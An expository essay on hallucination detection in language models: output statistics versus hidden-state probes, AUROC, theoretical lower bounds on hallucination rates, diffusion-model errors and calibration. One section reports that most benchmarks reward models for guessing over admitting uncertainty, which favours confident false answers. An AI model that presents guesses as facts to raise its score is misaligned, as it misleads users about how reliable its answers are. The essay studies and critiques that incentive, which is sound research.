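# Can output statistics alone tell a language model's reliable answers from its unreliable ones?

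## The question and the kinds of evidence a model offers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Engineers train it on a large body of writing, and people use it to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Some of its answers are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to be as fluent as the right ones. When a model presents something false as fact, researchers call it a hallucination, and they have built many methods for detecting hallucinations. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen of these methods on seventeen datasets.

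Many of these methods use output statistics, quantities that an evaluator computes from a model's answers or their probabilities without reading the model's internal activity. Examples are an answer's probability and how often the model repeats it. Such a statistic is useful to the extent that its values differ between right and wrong answers. When the values are the same, engineers tend to look for a better measurement. A more philosophical response is that no measurement of outputs will be enough, because telling right answers from wrong ones requires some notion of what the system represents.

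### From a prompt to an answer

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, short strings that are often a word or part of a word. For any text x, the model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, write these probabilities as M(x) = P(τ | x), where τ is any token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 0.70 to "Canberra" and 0.25 to "Sydney", with the remaining 0.05 spread over thousands of other tokens.

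The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in the text, and the next layer turns these lists into new ones. The network converts the last layer's hidden state at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), drawing on earlier work by Geva and colleagues, describes how this process produces a correct fact about a person. Early layers build up a hidden state at the person's name that encodes the person's attributes. Middle layers carry this information to the final position, and upper layers extract the requested attribute.

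Software then picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer A to a question Q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(A \mid Q) = \prod_{j} P(a_j \mid Q, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. Longer answers multiply more factors below one, which makes them less probable whether or not they are correct, so many scores average over tokens instead. Either score measures how likely the model is to produce that exact string, not how likely the answer is to be true. For example, "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" have different probabilities even though they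 make the same claim.

### What an evaluator can see

The access level is how much of this process an evaluator sees. At the lowest level, the evaluator can read one answer or ask the model to state its confidence in words. At the second level, the evaluator asks the same question several times with random sampling turned on and measures how much the answers agree; Li and colleagues used five repetitions. The third level adds token probabilities, usually for the tokens in the answer and a few of the likeliest alternatives at each step. At the fourth level, the evaluator reads hidden states, which requires running the model or having its developer's cooperation.

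Papers often call these levels black-box, gray-box and white-box, but they disagree about what each label covers. Li and colleagues count token probabilities as gray-box access. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) puts them under white-box, and *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) puts them under black-box. The labels also don't distinguish methods that use one answer from those that use several, a difference that *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) records in a separate column of its table of methods. Naming what the evaluator reads avoids the confusion.

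For questions that a model must answer with YES or NO, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give a good argument that more access to the model cannot reduce the available information. The final hidden state determines the margin, which is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and the sign of the margin determines the answer. Each step can discard information but cannot add any. The best possible method that reads the margin is therefore at least as good as the best that reads only the answer, and the best that reads the hidden state is at least as good as either. Repeated answers fit this ordering less neatly because they reveal whole alternative answers, which the probabilities along a single answer do not.

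Outsiders often cannot access the upper levels. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, note that frontier models do not provide hidden states. Token probabilities are also becoming less available. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature, the setting that controls how random the drawing is. Microsoft's 2025 documentation had already listed log probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. Outside evaluators of such models have only the answers, and on Astra they cannot adjust how random the repeated answers are.

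A track record is a set of past answers that someone has marked correct or incorrect. An evaluator at any access level may or may not have one.

| What the evaluator reads | A score that needs no marked answers | A score that uses marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Confidence that the model states in words | A classifier fitted to visible features such as length and format, as in Villuri and colleagues |
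| Repeated answers | Share of the answers that agree | Past accuracy at each degree of agreement |
| Token probabilities | Average probability per token | A network trained on probability sequences, as in Goldshtein and colleagues |
| Hidden states | Spread of the hidden states across repeated answers | A probe |

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label such as true or false. The usual linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A high total means "true" and a low one means "false". Because the probe learns its weights from labelled examples, most probes need labels as well as hidden states. Li and colleagues obtained their labels by giving a second language model the reference answers and having it grade each response.

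### One association behind two answers

Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned a strong association between "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" because the two occur together very often in its training text. The association leads the model to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. It also leads the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong, since he was born in Honolulu. In fact, Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and worked and taught in Chicago. If "studied" is changed to "worked", the example does show one association producing both a correct and an incorrect answer. The example is hypothetical, but Cheang and colleagues went on to test the pattern on two open models.

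Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 after both prompts. An evaluator who reads one answer to each prompt sees "Chicago" both times. If the evaluator samples ten answers to each prompt, about eight in each set will be "Chicago", and the token probability is 0.8 in both cases. The evaluator can't tell from these numbers that the birthplace is the wrong answer. Experiments would have to test whether the hidden states differ.

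Other errors are easier to detect. Cheang and colleagues contrast Obama with "Brenda Johnston", a name about which the model has learned nothing. When asked for her birthplace, the model may answer "Portland", but it spreads its probability over many cities. Low probability and disagreement among repeated answers would both reveal this error.

### True, reliable, relied upon, honest

Discussions of whether to trust a model's answers conflate several properties, though an answer can have one without the others. Whether an answer is true depends on the answer and the world. "Chicago" is a true answer to the question of where Obama worked, however the model arrived at it.

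Reliability describes how a source performs over a range of questions. A model that names the right birthplace for 95 out of 100 people is reliable on birthplaces, but it may still get Obama's wrong.

Justified reliance depends on the user's reason for accepting an answer. Someone who has checked the model on a hundred similar questions has a reason to accept its next answer, but an assured tone is a poor reason, even when the answer is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cite a 2024 study by Church in which students trusted wrong answers because of their authoritative tone.

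A source is trustworthy, in the sense of honest, if it presents as true only what it believes to be true. Honesty differs from accuracy, because honest people make mistakes and liars often say true things. Whether language models can be honest or dishonest at all is disputed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report an argument by Hicks and colleagues that these models lack any intent regarding the truth of their outputs, which would make them neither. A score that separates true answers from false ones can give a user good reason to rely on the high-scoring answers without showing whether the model is honest.

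### Measuring separation

The standard measure of how well a score separates right from wrong answers is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four answers are enough to show the calculation, here with invented token probabilities as the scores:

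| Completion | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama worked in the city of Chicago | Yes | 0.8 |
| Marie Curie was born in the city of Warsaw | Yes | 0.6 |
| Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago | No | 0.8 |
| Brenda Johnston was born in the city of Portland | No | 0.1 |

Two correct and two wrong answers make four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Both correct answers score higher than Portland, which gives two wins. The correct answer about Obama's workplace ties with Chicago, the wrong answer about his birthplace, and a tie counts as half a win. Warsaw, the other correct answer, scores lower than Chicago. The total is 2.5 out of 4, so the AUROC is 0.625. If a second error like Portland replaced the Obama error, the same score would have an AUROC of 1. The AUROC therefore depends on which errors a test happens to contain, and a score can have a high AUROC and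 still fail completely on one kind of error.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so it does not measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. It does not depend on the cut-off between acceptance and rejection either, so it can be high even when accuracy is poor. Villuri and colleagues asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, with half of the conclusions valid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet its margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the cut-off by a single fitted amount raised accuracy to 81%.

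Results from Li and colleagues give a sense of typical values. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence scored 0.68, the better of two checks for contradiction or overlap among repeated answers 0.74, token likelihood 0.76 and the best hidden-state method 0.82. Scores rose with greater access to the model, but the last gain may not come from access alone, because the hidden-state method also uses training answers marked right or wrong and the token-likelihood score does not. On a multilingual test with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the order was reversed, with the best method using probabilities scoring 0.80 and the best using hidden states 0.75. This is compatible with the argument that information can only be lost on the way to the answer, because that argument concerns the best possible method at each level of access, and existing detectors may extract much less information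 than is there.

### The argument and its rivals

The case for looking beyond outputs to what a system represents has three premises:

1. A right answer and a wrong answer can have the same output statistics.
2. Separating two such answers requires some further difference between them.
3. That difference lies in what the system represents.

In this argument, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, can be accurate or inaccurate, and is used by the system accordingly. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to meet that description. In the Obama case, premise 3 concerns whether the model has a state that stands for his birthplace, as distinct from a general link between him and a city.

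The first premise is easy to support for any particular statistic. Goldshtein and colleagues describe a model that splits its probability between "big" and "small", and another that splits it between "big" and "huge" with the same probabilities. A detector that receives only these probabilities must give both cases the same score. The premise does not specify how often such cases occur. The second premise is nearly a logical truth, but it leaves open whether the further difference is inside the model, in the outputs, in the world, or in the evaluator's records. Most of the dispute is about the third premise. It is a claim of necessity, so the failure of one statistic cannot establish it, and a method that separated reliable from unreliable answers without drawing on representation would count against it.

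One rival view is that an evaluator lacks only labelled errors. Given enough answers marked right or wrong, the evaluator could learn that this model often gets birthplaces wrong for people with strong ties to another city. The evaluator could then discount the answer about Obama without any theory of what the model represents.

Knowledge of the subject is another candidate. Anyone with a biography of Obama can easily tell the two Chicagos apart. Cheang and colleagues recommend adding external checks, such as fact-checking modules and document retrieval systems.

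Two answers that match on one output statistic may differ on another, so a better statistic might still tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. For example, the second most probable token might be "Honolulu" after the birthplace prompt and "Washington" after the workplace prompt. A detector that uses the candidate tokens as well as their probabilities could pick up that difference. Goldshtein and colleagues built such a detector. Its average AUROC across three open models and three question-answering datasets was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for a trained detector that used only the probabilities.

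## Explaining outputs by the training objective and the training data

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, software adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast collection of text. Post-training then refines the model's behaviour as an assistant. The pretraining objective does not measure whether the text is true. When a model answers "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital and "Portland" to one about Brenda Johnston's birthplace, it is continuing the text in a likely way both times. This suggests a blunt explanation of why output statistics fail, which is that the same process produces true and false answers, so perhaps nothing about the model separates them.

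### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, give a philosophical version of this one-process view, using the concept of bullshit from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt writes that lies misrepresent the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them. A bullshitter may do neither, but he misleads people about what he is up to. For example, someone who bluffs through a job interview with technical phrases wants to seem knowledgeable and doesn't care whether the phrases are accurate.

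The argument has five steps:

1. A language model's primary goal, insofar as it has one, is to produce human-like text, which it does by estimating how likely each word is to come next.
2. Its designers built it to give the impression of representing the world accurately, not to do so. It therefore has no concern for whether its outputs are true.
3. Lying and hallucinating both require some concern for truth, so the model's false outputs are neither lies nor hallucinations.
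4. Text produced without concern for its truth is bullshit.
5. The model's outputs are therefore bullshit, and this includes the true ones.

Hicks and colleagues call bullshit in the sense of step 4 "soft". "Hard" bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. They suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT may also produce hard bullshit, if its design gives it intentions, because it is designed to seem concerned with truth. The passage from Frankfurt fits hard bullshit better. Soft bullshit requires less, so the conclusion is easier to reach.

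Step 1 supports the argument less than it seems to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, so the word-by-word format does not limit what the distribution can capture. Step 1 also describes only pretraining. Post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so developers select for accuracy to some extent. Whether this gives the model a concern for truth is a separate question.

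Even if this whole argument is sound, true and false outputs could still be separable. An eight-digit pocket calculator that drops surplus digits gives 1 ÷ 4 × 4 = 1, which is right, and 1 ÷ 3 × 3 = 0.9999999, which is wrong. The same process produces both results, and nothing in it checks whether they are true. The description "it performs arithmetic on eight digits" is too coarse to distinguish them, but a technician could do so by checking whether the division step dropped any digits.

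The explanation that a model "continues text in a likely way" is coarse in the same sense, because the training objective specifies what engineers rewarded, not how the network achieves it. Published text about capital cities is mostly right, and a network could predict it well through internal steps that differ between well-supported and poorly supported answers. Only experiments can show whether it does. Hicks and colleagues' conclusion is about honesty, and a model that is neither honest nor dishonest could still give answers that are easy to sort by reliability.

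### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a more precise account in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, deriving error rates from the training process. They ask how often a pretrained model would be expected to make things up even if its training text contained no falsehoods.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" considers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts, such as a post reporting that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. In the paper's simplified setting, a fixed distribution generates the training documents, each document contains at most one such fact, and the model writes new documents without a prompt. The model is calibrated in a special sense. The pieces of information that it generates with a given probability must, on average, appear in natural text with that same probability.

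The next step of the argument concerns facts that are missing from the training text but will appear in future documents. A statistical estimate due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing puts their share of future facts at the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If 200 out of 1,000 sampled facts occur only once, about 20% of future facts should be new. A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability on statements that were not in its training text. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

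For n training documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the fraction of facts that appear exactly once. The bound holds for at least 99% of training sets, on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely on average to be true. The last two terms are small when the training set is large and there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

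The bound does not apply to every kind of error. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules. They also find none for a model to invent article titles, since most real titles appear many times online. When models do make up references, the cause must be something else, perhaps limited capacity.

### Generating answers and checking them

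Kalai and colleagues extended this result in 2025 by linking generation to binary classification, the task of sorting items into two classes. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now build a test that is half valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half errors, drawn uniformly from E. Any language model can take this test if an evaluator counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem relates the model's error rate as a writer, err, to its error rate on the test, err_iiv (for "is it valid"):

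$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration at the cut-off. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the cut-off and the total the training distribution assigns to the same statements. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities above the cut-off would improve the model's predictions.

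The proof covers the two ways the test can fail. If the test wrongly accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, so it generates the error more often than a uniform draw from the errors would. If the test wrongly rejects valid statements, these make up some share of the training distribution, and a calibrated model puts an equal share of its own probability on statements at or below the cut-off. Valid statements can account for very little of that share, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors must make up the rest. The factor of 2 appears because each class makes up half of the test.

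An invented example illustrates the theorem. Suppose there are 100 people, and each person's true birthday is equally likely to come up in the training text. There are 100 valid statements and, with 364 wrong dates per person, 36,400 possible errors. The training sample covers only 80 of the people. The model gives each of these 80 birthdays a probability of 0.01 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people. Each of those statements falls just below the cut-off of 1/36,400, so the test rejects the 20 true birthdays among them, which carry a tenth of the test's total weight. Since δ is zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%.

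### A bound on the rate does not mark the errors

In this example, about one output in five is false, but the probabilities separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999). Every statement with a probability of 0.01 is true, and almost every statement with a lower probability is false. An evaluator who can see the probabilities could remove all the errors by discarding the lower-probability statements, losing only an occasional correct guess.

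A second model could instead give one invented date for each of the 20 unfamiliar people, with a probability of 0.01 for each of these statements. Its error rate is also about 20%, but its true and false statements all have the same probability, so the AUROC is 0.5. This model is miscalibrated (δ is about 0.2), and the theorem gives no useful bound for it. The two models make errors about equally often, but probability separates right from wrong answers only for the first, so a model's error rate does not show whether an output statistic can separate them.

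Kalai and Vempala cite work in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal weights, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions, and they consider these results consistent with their theorem. A model trained to predict text well will generate some statements that can be identified as doubtful from its own probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for models that respond to prompts and may say "I don't know". For N training examples, the error rate is at least the share of examples whose prompt is answered only once in the training data, minus δ, minus a small term for the number of wrong answers, minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The last term weakens the bound for smaller training sets. In the birthday example with δ at zero, the bound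 is only about 8% for a million training examples and reaches 18% at around 100 million. The bound cannot be improved much for large training sets, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above the share of facts seen once.

In this account, errors can come from a model that is too simple for its task as well as from rare facts. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It bases its prediction only on "out of", so it gives the same answer to both and errs at least half the time. Poor fit may also explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning,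 spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. The statistics of rare facts would not have predicted the wrong counts, because missing facts did not cause them.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

These theorems are about pretraining. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for models that stay calibrated to their training text. A system that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but its outputs would match the distribution of human text poorly. The theorems therefore don't explain why errors survive post-training, when developers could teach a model to decline to answer.

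Their explanation is that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% likely to be right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by declining, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score answers this way. Developers use these scores to choose among models, which favours models that guess.

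The proposed remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being correct loses 1.8 points on average.

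*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also tested a simple filter on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system declined to answer. The filter reduced both errors and correct answers in all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

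This explains why a model might fail to act on a sign that it is probably wrong. It doesn't prove that every error comes with such a sign. A penalty helps only to the extent that the model has information that distinguishes the answers it should withhold from the rest.

### The rebuttal from architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer must always produce a next token, so it cannot withhold an answer. They hold that its probabilities reflect how much precedent a phrase has in the training text, not what the model knows. "I don't know" is therefore another learned phrase, and better scoring can change how often the model uses it but cannot give the model a basis for using it in the right places. The argument rests on their claim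 that transformers model associations among tokens and do not represent the world at all.

Ackermann and Emanuilov base their argument on a system they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks a model's proposed answer against a structured store of facts and forces an abstention if the answer fails. They report that it prevented all false answers and never forced an abstention by mistake. They conclude that only an external check of this sort can eliminate hallucination.

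Kalai and colleagues could reply that half of their paper derives hallucination from pretraining, not incentives, and that this derivation applies to any model that fits a distribution of text, transformer or not. They could add that a model that must emit tokens can still decline to answer, because "I don't know" consists of tokens. To decline at the right moments, the model needs only some quantity that tends to be lower when it is wrong, not an inner grasp of its own ignorance. For arbitrary facts, precedent in the training text is such a quantity, and in the first birthday example it is nearly perfect.

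The Licensing Oracle doesn't justify the word "only" either. It shows that a store of facts is enough to catch errors on the topics the store covers, but it doesn't show that such a store is necessary. The result also supports a rival to the claim that telling reliable answers from unreliable ones requires some notion of what the system represents, because the check uses knowledge of the subject matter and would work just as well if transformers represented nothing. Ackermann and Emanuilov believe that transformers do represent nothing, but their argument starts from the training objective and the training text, so it has the same gap as the one-process argument.

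OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 has significantly fewer hallucinations, especially when reasoning, but still has some. Either better incentives or a structural cause that can't be removed could produce this pattern, so it doesn't settle which side is right. The replies don't refute one of Ackermann and Emanuilov's points, that a high probability can reflect how often people repeat something and not whether it is true. The theorems don't address this problem because they assume error-free training text.

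### Hallucination as low density

That assumption also affects what "true" means in the theorems. *Innovation: An Almost Characterization of Hallucination* (2026), a later paper on Kalai and Vempala's framework, notes that the framework has no semantic notion of truth and treats anything the distribution of documents could produce as a fact. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia.

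Work on image generators turns this idea into an explicit definition. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Let q(x) be the density of the real data at x, which is high for typical data and zero for things that never occur. For some very small threshold ε, the hallucinations are

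$$H_\varepsilon(q) = \{x : q(x) \le \varepsilon\}$$

This formula has ≤ where Aithal and colleagues write <. They usually set ε to zero or close to it, and at zero the strict inequality would count nothing as a hallucination, because a density is never negative.

Aithal and colleagues' simplest experiment used numbers instead of images. They drew 50,000 training points from three narrow clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3, trained a diffusion model on them and generated 100 million samples. Some samples fell in the gaps between clusters, where the real data had almost no density. At each step, the model follows an estimate of the direction in which density rises. The true direction flips abruptly between two clusters, but the network smooths this into a gradual change, so some samples end up in the gaps. When they replaced the learned estimate with the true one, no samples landed there.

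They found similar errors in images. In one training set, each image had separate columns for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape was present half of the time. The trained model sometimes drew two of the same shape in one image, which never happened in the training data. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with missing or extra fingers.

Aithal and colleagues used a filter to catch such outputs. At each step, the model predicts the final image. This prediction stabilizes for images without hallucinations but keeps changing for hallucinated ones. The filter computes the variance of the prediction over a range of steps and discards samples with high variance.

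| Test | Hallucinations removed | Sound outputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points in a grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

How useful these rates are depends on how common errors are. About 5% of the generated shape images were hallucinations. With errors that common, a filter that removes 95% of the faulty images and 5% of the sound ones discards roughly equal numbers of each.

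The filter uses the model's intermediate predictions rather than measuring density, so the access it needs is closer to that for reading hidden states than for computing an output statistic. Aithal and colleagues knew q exactly only for the synthetic data they had designed. Nobody knows the density of all possible photographs of hands, so for that test they labelled about 130 images themselves, using their knowledge of anatomy to judge whether each hand had five fingers.

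Language models raise a further difficulty because an evaluator who reads token probabilities sees the model's distribution, which can differ from the distribution of the training data. In the invented Obama example, the model assigns "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 as his birthplace, although text that says so is rare. An evaluator could identify this answer as a hallucination from its low density under the data distribution, but not from the model's probability.

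### Discoveries and misconceptions

The philosopher Charles Rathkopf, in *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2026), accepts the density definition for synthetic data but not for science, where researchers want models to find structure that is not explicit in the training data. His objection would apply even if an evaluator knew q exactly. A sample between known clusters may be an error or a discovery, so a filter that discards everything unusual risks removing the outputs scientists could learn the most from.

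The objection to Aithal and colleagues' definition succeeds if q is the distribution of the training sample. But q could instead be the distribution of everything that really occurs. A genuine discovery would then have some density, and with the threshold at zero the definition wouldn't count it as a hallucination. For example, six-fingered hands do occur, even if nobody in a photographic dataset has one. Read this way, however, the definition is no longer useful, because applying it requires already knowing what the world contains.

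Rathkopf's more basic objection is that agreement with data is the wrong standard. He draws on James Bogen and James Woodward's argument that scientists use data as evidence about phenomena and do not aim to describe the data. Instruments and sampling choices shape any dataset. Researchers should therefore judge a model's outputs by how accurately they describe the protein or weather system under study, whether or not the outputs resemble the training data.

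Common misconceptions pose the opposite problem, because they are false but typical of human text, so a density test accepts them. For example, many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Kalai and Vempala report that other researchers call such errors "imitative falsehoods", and Kalai and colleagues classify them as "garbage in, garbage out". The birthday example depends on excluding them. If the training text had contained a wrong date for one of the 80 familiar people, the model would have given that date a probability of 0.01, the same as the true ones.

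Discoveries and misconceptions show that density and truth can vary independently. Even a perfect estimate of density would not help identify unusual truths or popular falsehoods.

### Misrepresenting the target

Rathkopf proposes a definition that refers to the subject of the output instead of the data. A hallucination is an output of a generative model that meets three conditions:

1. It misrepresents its target under the canonical interpretation of outputs of that kind, meaning the standard way in which people read them.
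2. The misrepresentation is not strategic. This excludes idealisations, such as a frictionless plane in physics, which scientists introduce on purpose and allow for in their reasoning.
3. The model's generative activity produced the misrepresentation. The model did not inherit it from the training data or from what the user supplied.

This definition and the density definition, with q as the distribution of the training data, classify four kinds of output as follows:

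| Output | True? | Hallucination by density? | Hallucination for Rathkopf? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | Yes | No | No |
| A misconception copied from the training text | No | No | No, because it is inherited |
| An invented birthday | No | Yes | Yes |
| A correct protein structure unlike any in the data | Yes | Yes | No |

Rathkopf's definition classifies the discovery correctly. Like the density definition, it doesn't count the misconception about the Great Wall as a hallucination, but in this case because the model didn't originate the error. This is a sensible way to use the word "hallucination", but users want to avoid false answers whatever their origin. Even a perfect detector of hallucinations in Rathkopf's sense would not flag that misconception.

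Although the definition uses the word "misrepresents", it does not support the third premise of the case for looking beyond outputs, that the difference between right and wrong answers lies in what the system represents. For Rathkopf, whether an output represents anything depends on how people draw inferences from it. He gives the example of a website that shows computer-generated pictures of cats. People normally take a photograph to show a particular animal, and by that standard the pictures misrepresent, because no such cats exist. This judgment does not depend on the state of the network that generated the pictures. Similarly, a misprint in a railway timetable misrepresents when a train leaves, although the printing press represents nothing about trains. Rathkopf also says it is unclear whether individual parameters of a deep network represent anything.

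The third condition refers to the model only as the cause of the error. One could check where the error came from by comparing the output with the training data and the prompt. Rathkopf's definition is therefore compatible with Hicks and colleagues' view that the model has no concern for truth. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system misrepresents what it "sees". On Rathkopf's account, the misrepresentation is in the output, and the system need not see anything.

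Leaving the matter to users' interpretation is difficult because whether a sentence is a hallucination then depends on what the reader takes the text to be. "Obama was born in Chicago" is an error in a biography but harmless in a novel. A chatbot can be used for both, and its standard interpretation is less settled than that of a photograph or a diagram of a molecule. Still, a company's warning that answers may be false would not alone stop false answers from being hallucinations. On Rathkopf's view, an output can misrepresent without misleading anyone, just as an optical illusion remains an illusion for people who know about it. An account based on the model's own states would instead have to explain what makes one of those states about Obama's birthplace, and what makes it wrong.

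Rathkopf's definition also doesn't include a procedure for finding hallucinations. To apply the first condition, an evaluator must know something about the target, such as which parts of a protein have no fixed shape. Rathkopf accepts this and recommends that scientists build their knowledge of the subject into checks around the model. The developers of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and SEEDS, which generates weather forecasts, have done this. He warns that it may be impossible to build a reliable procedure around a generative model where no such knowledge exists.

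## Calibrated confidence

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a model that attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. The confidence is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

This differs from calibration in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, which concerns frequencies in text and not correctness.

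The usual measure of departures from calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts N answers by confidence, divides them into K bins and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\bigr|$$

Here n_k is the number of answers in bin k. Suppose half the answers have an average confidence of 0.95 but 85% of them are correct, while the other half have an average confidence of 0.6 and 60% are correct. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

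### Three sources of a confidence score

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. This works best when the prompt lists the possible answers with letters, so that the answer is a single token such as "B". In free text, the probability of a correct answer is split among its different wordings, so each wording gets only part of it.

P(True) avoids this problem by turning any answer into a two-way choice. After the model answers a question, the evaluator shows it the question and the proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "true".

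A model can also state a percentage in words. This requires only text, so it works without token probabilities.

These numbers may not measure degrees of belief. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider it plausible but unproven that language models have degrees of belief, and say that existing techniques may fail to measure them even if they exist. Good calibration would not settle the question because, as Stephanie Lin and colleagues pointed out, a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. A user can still rely on a calibrated number to sort answers, whatever produces it.

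### How well calibrated models are

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that the models' probabilities were not well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found good calibration on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

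The result depended on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. To use it correctly, a model must judge whether each of the other options is wrong, instead of only comparing concrete answers with each other.

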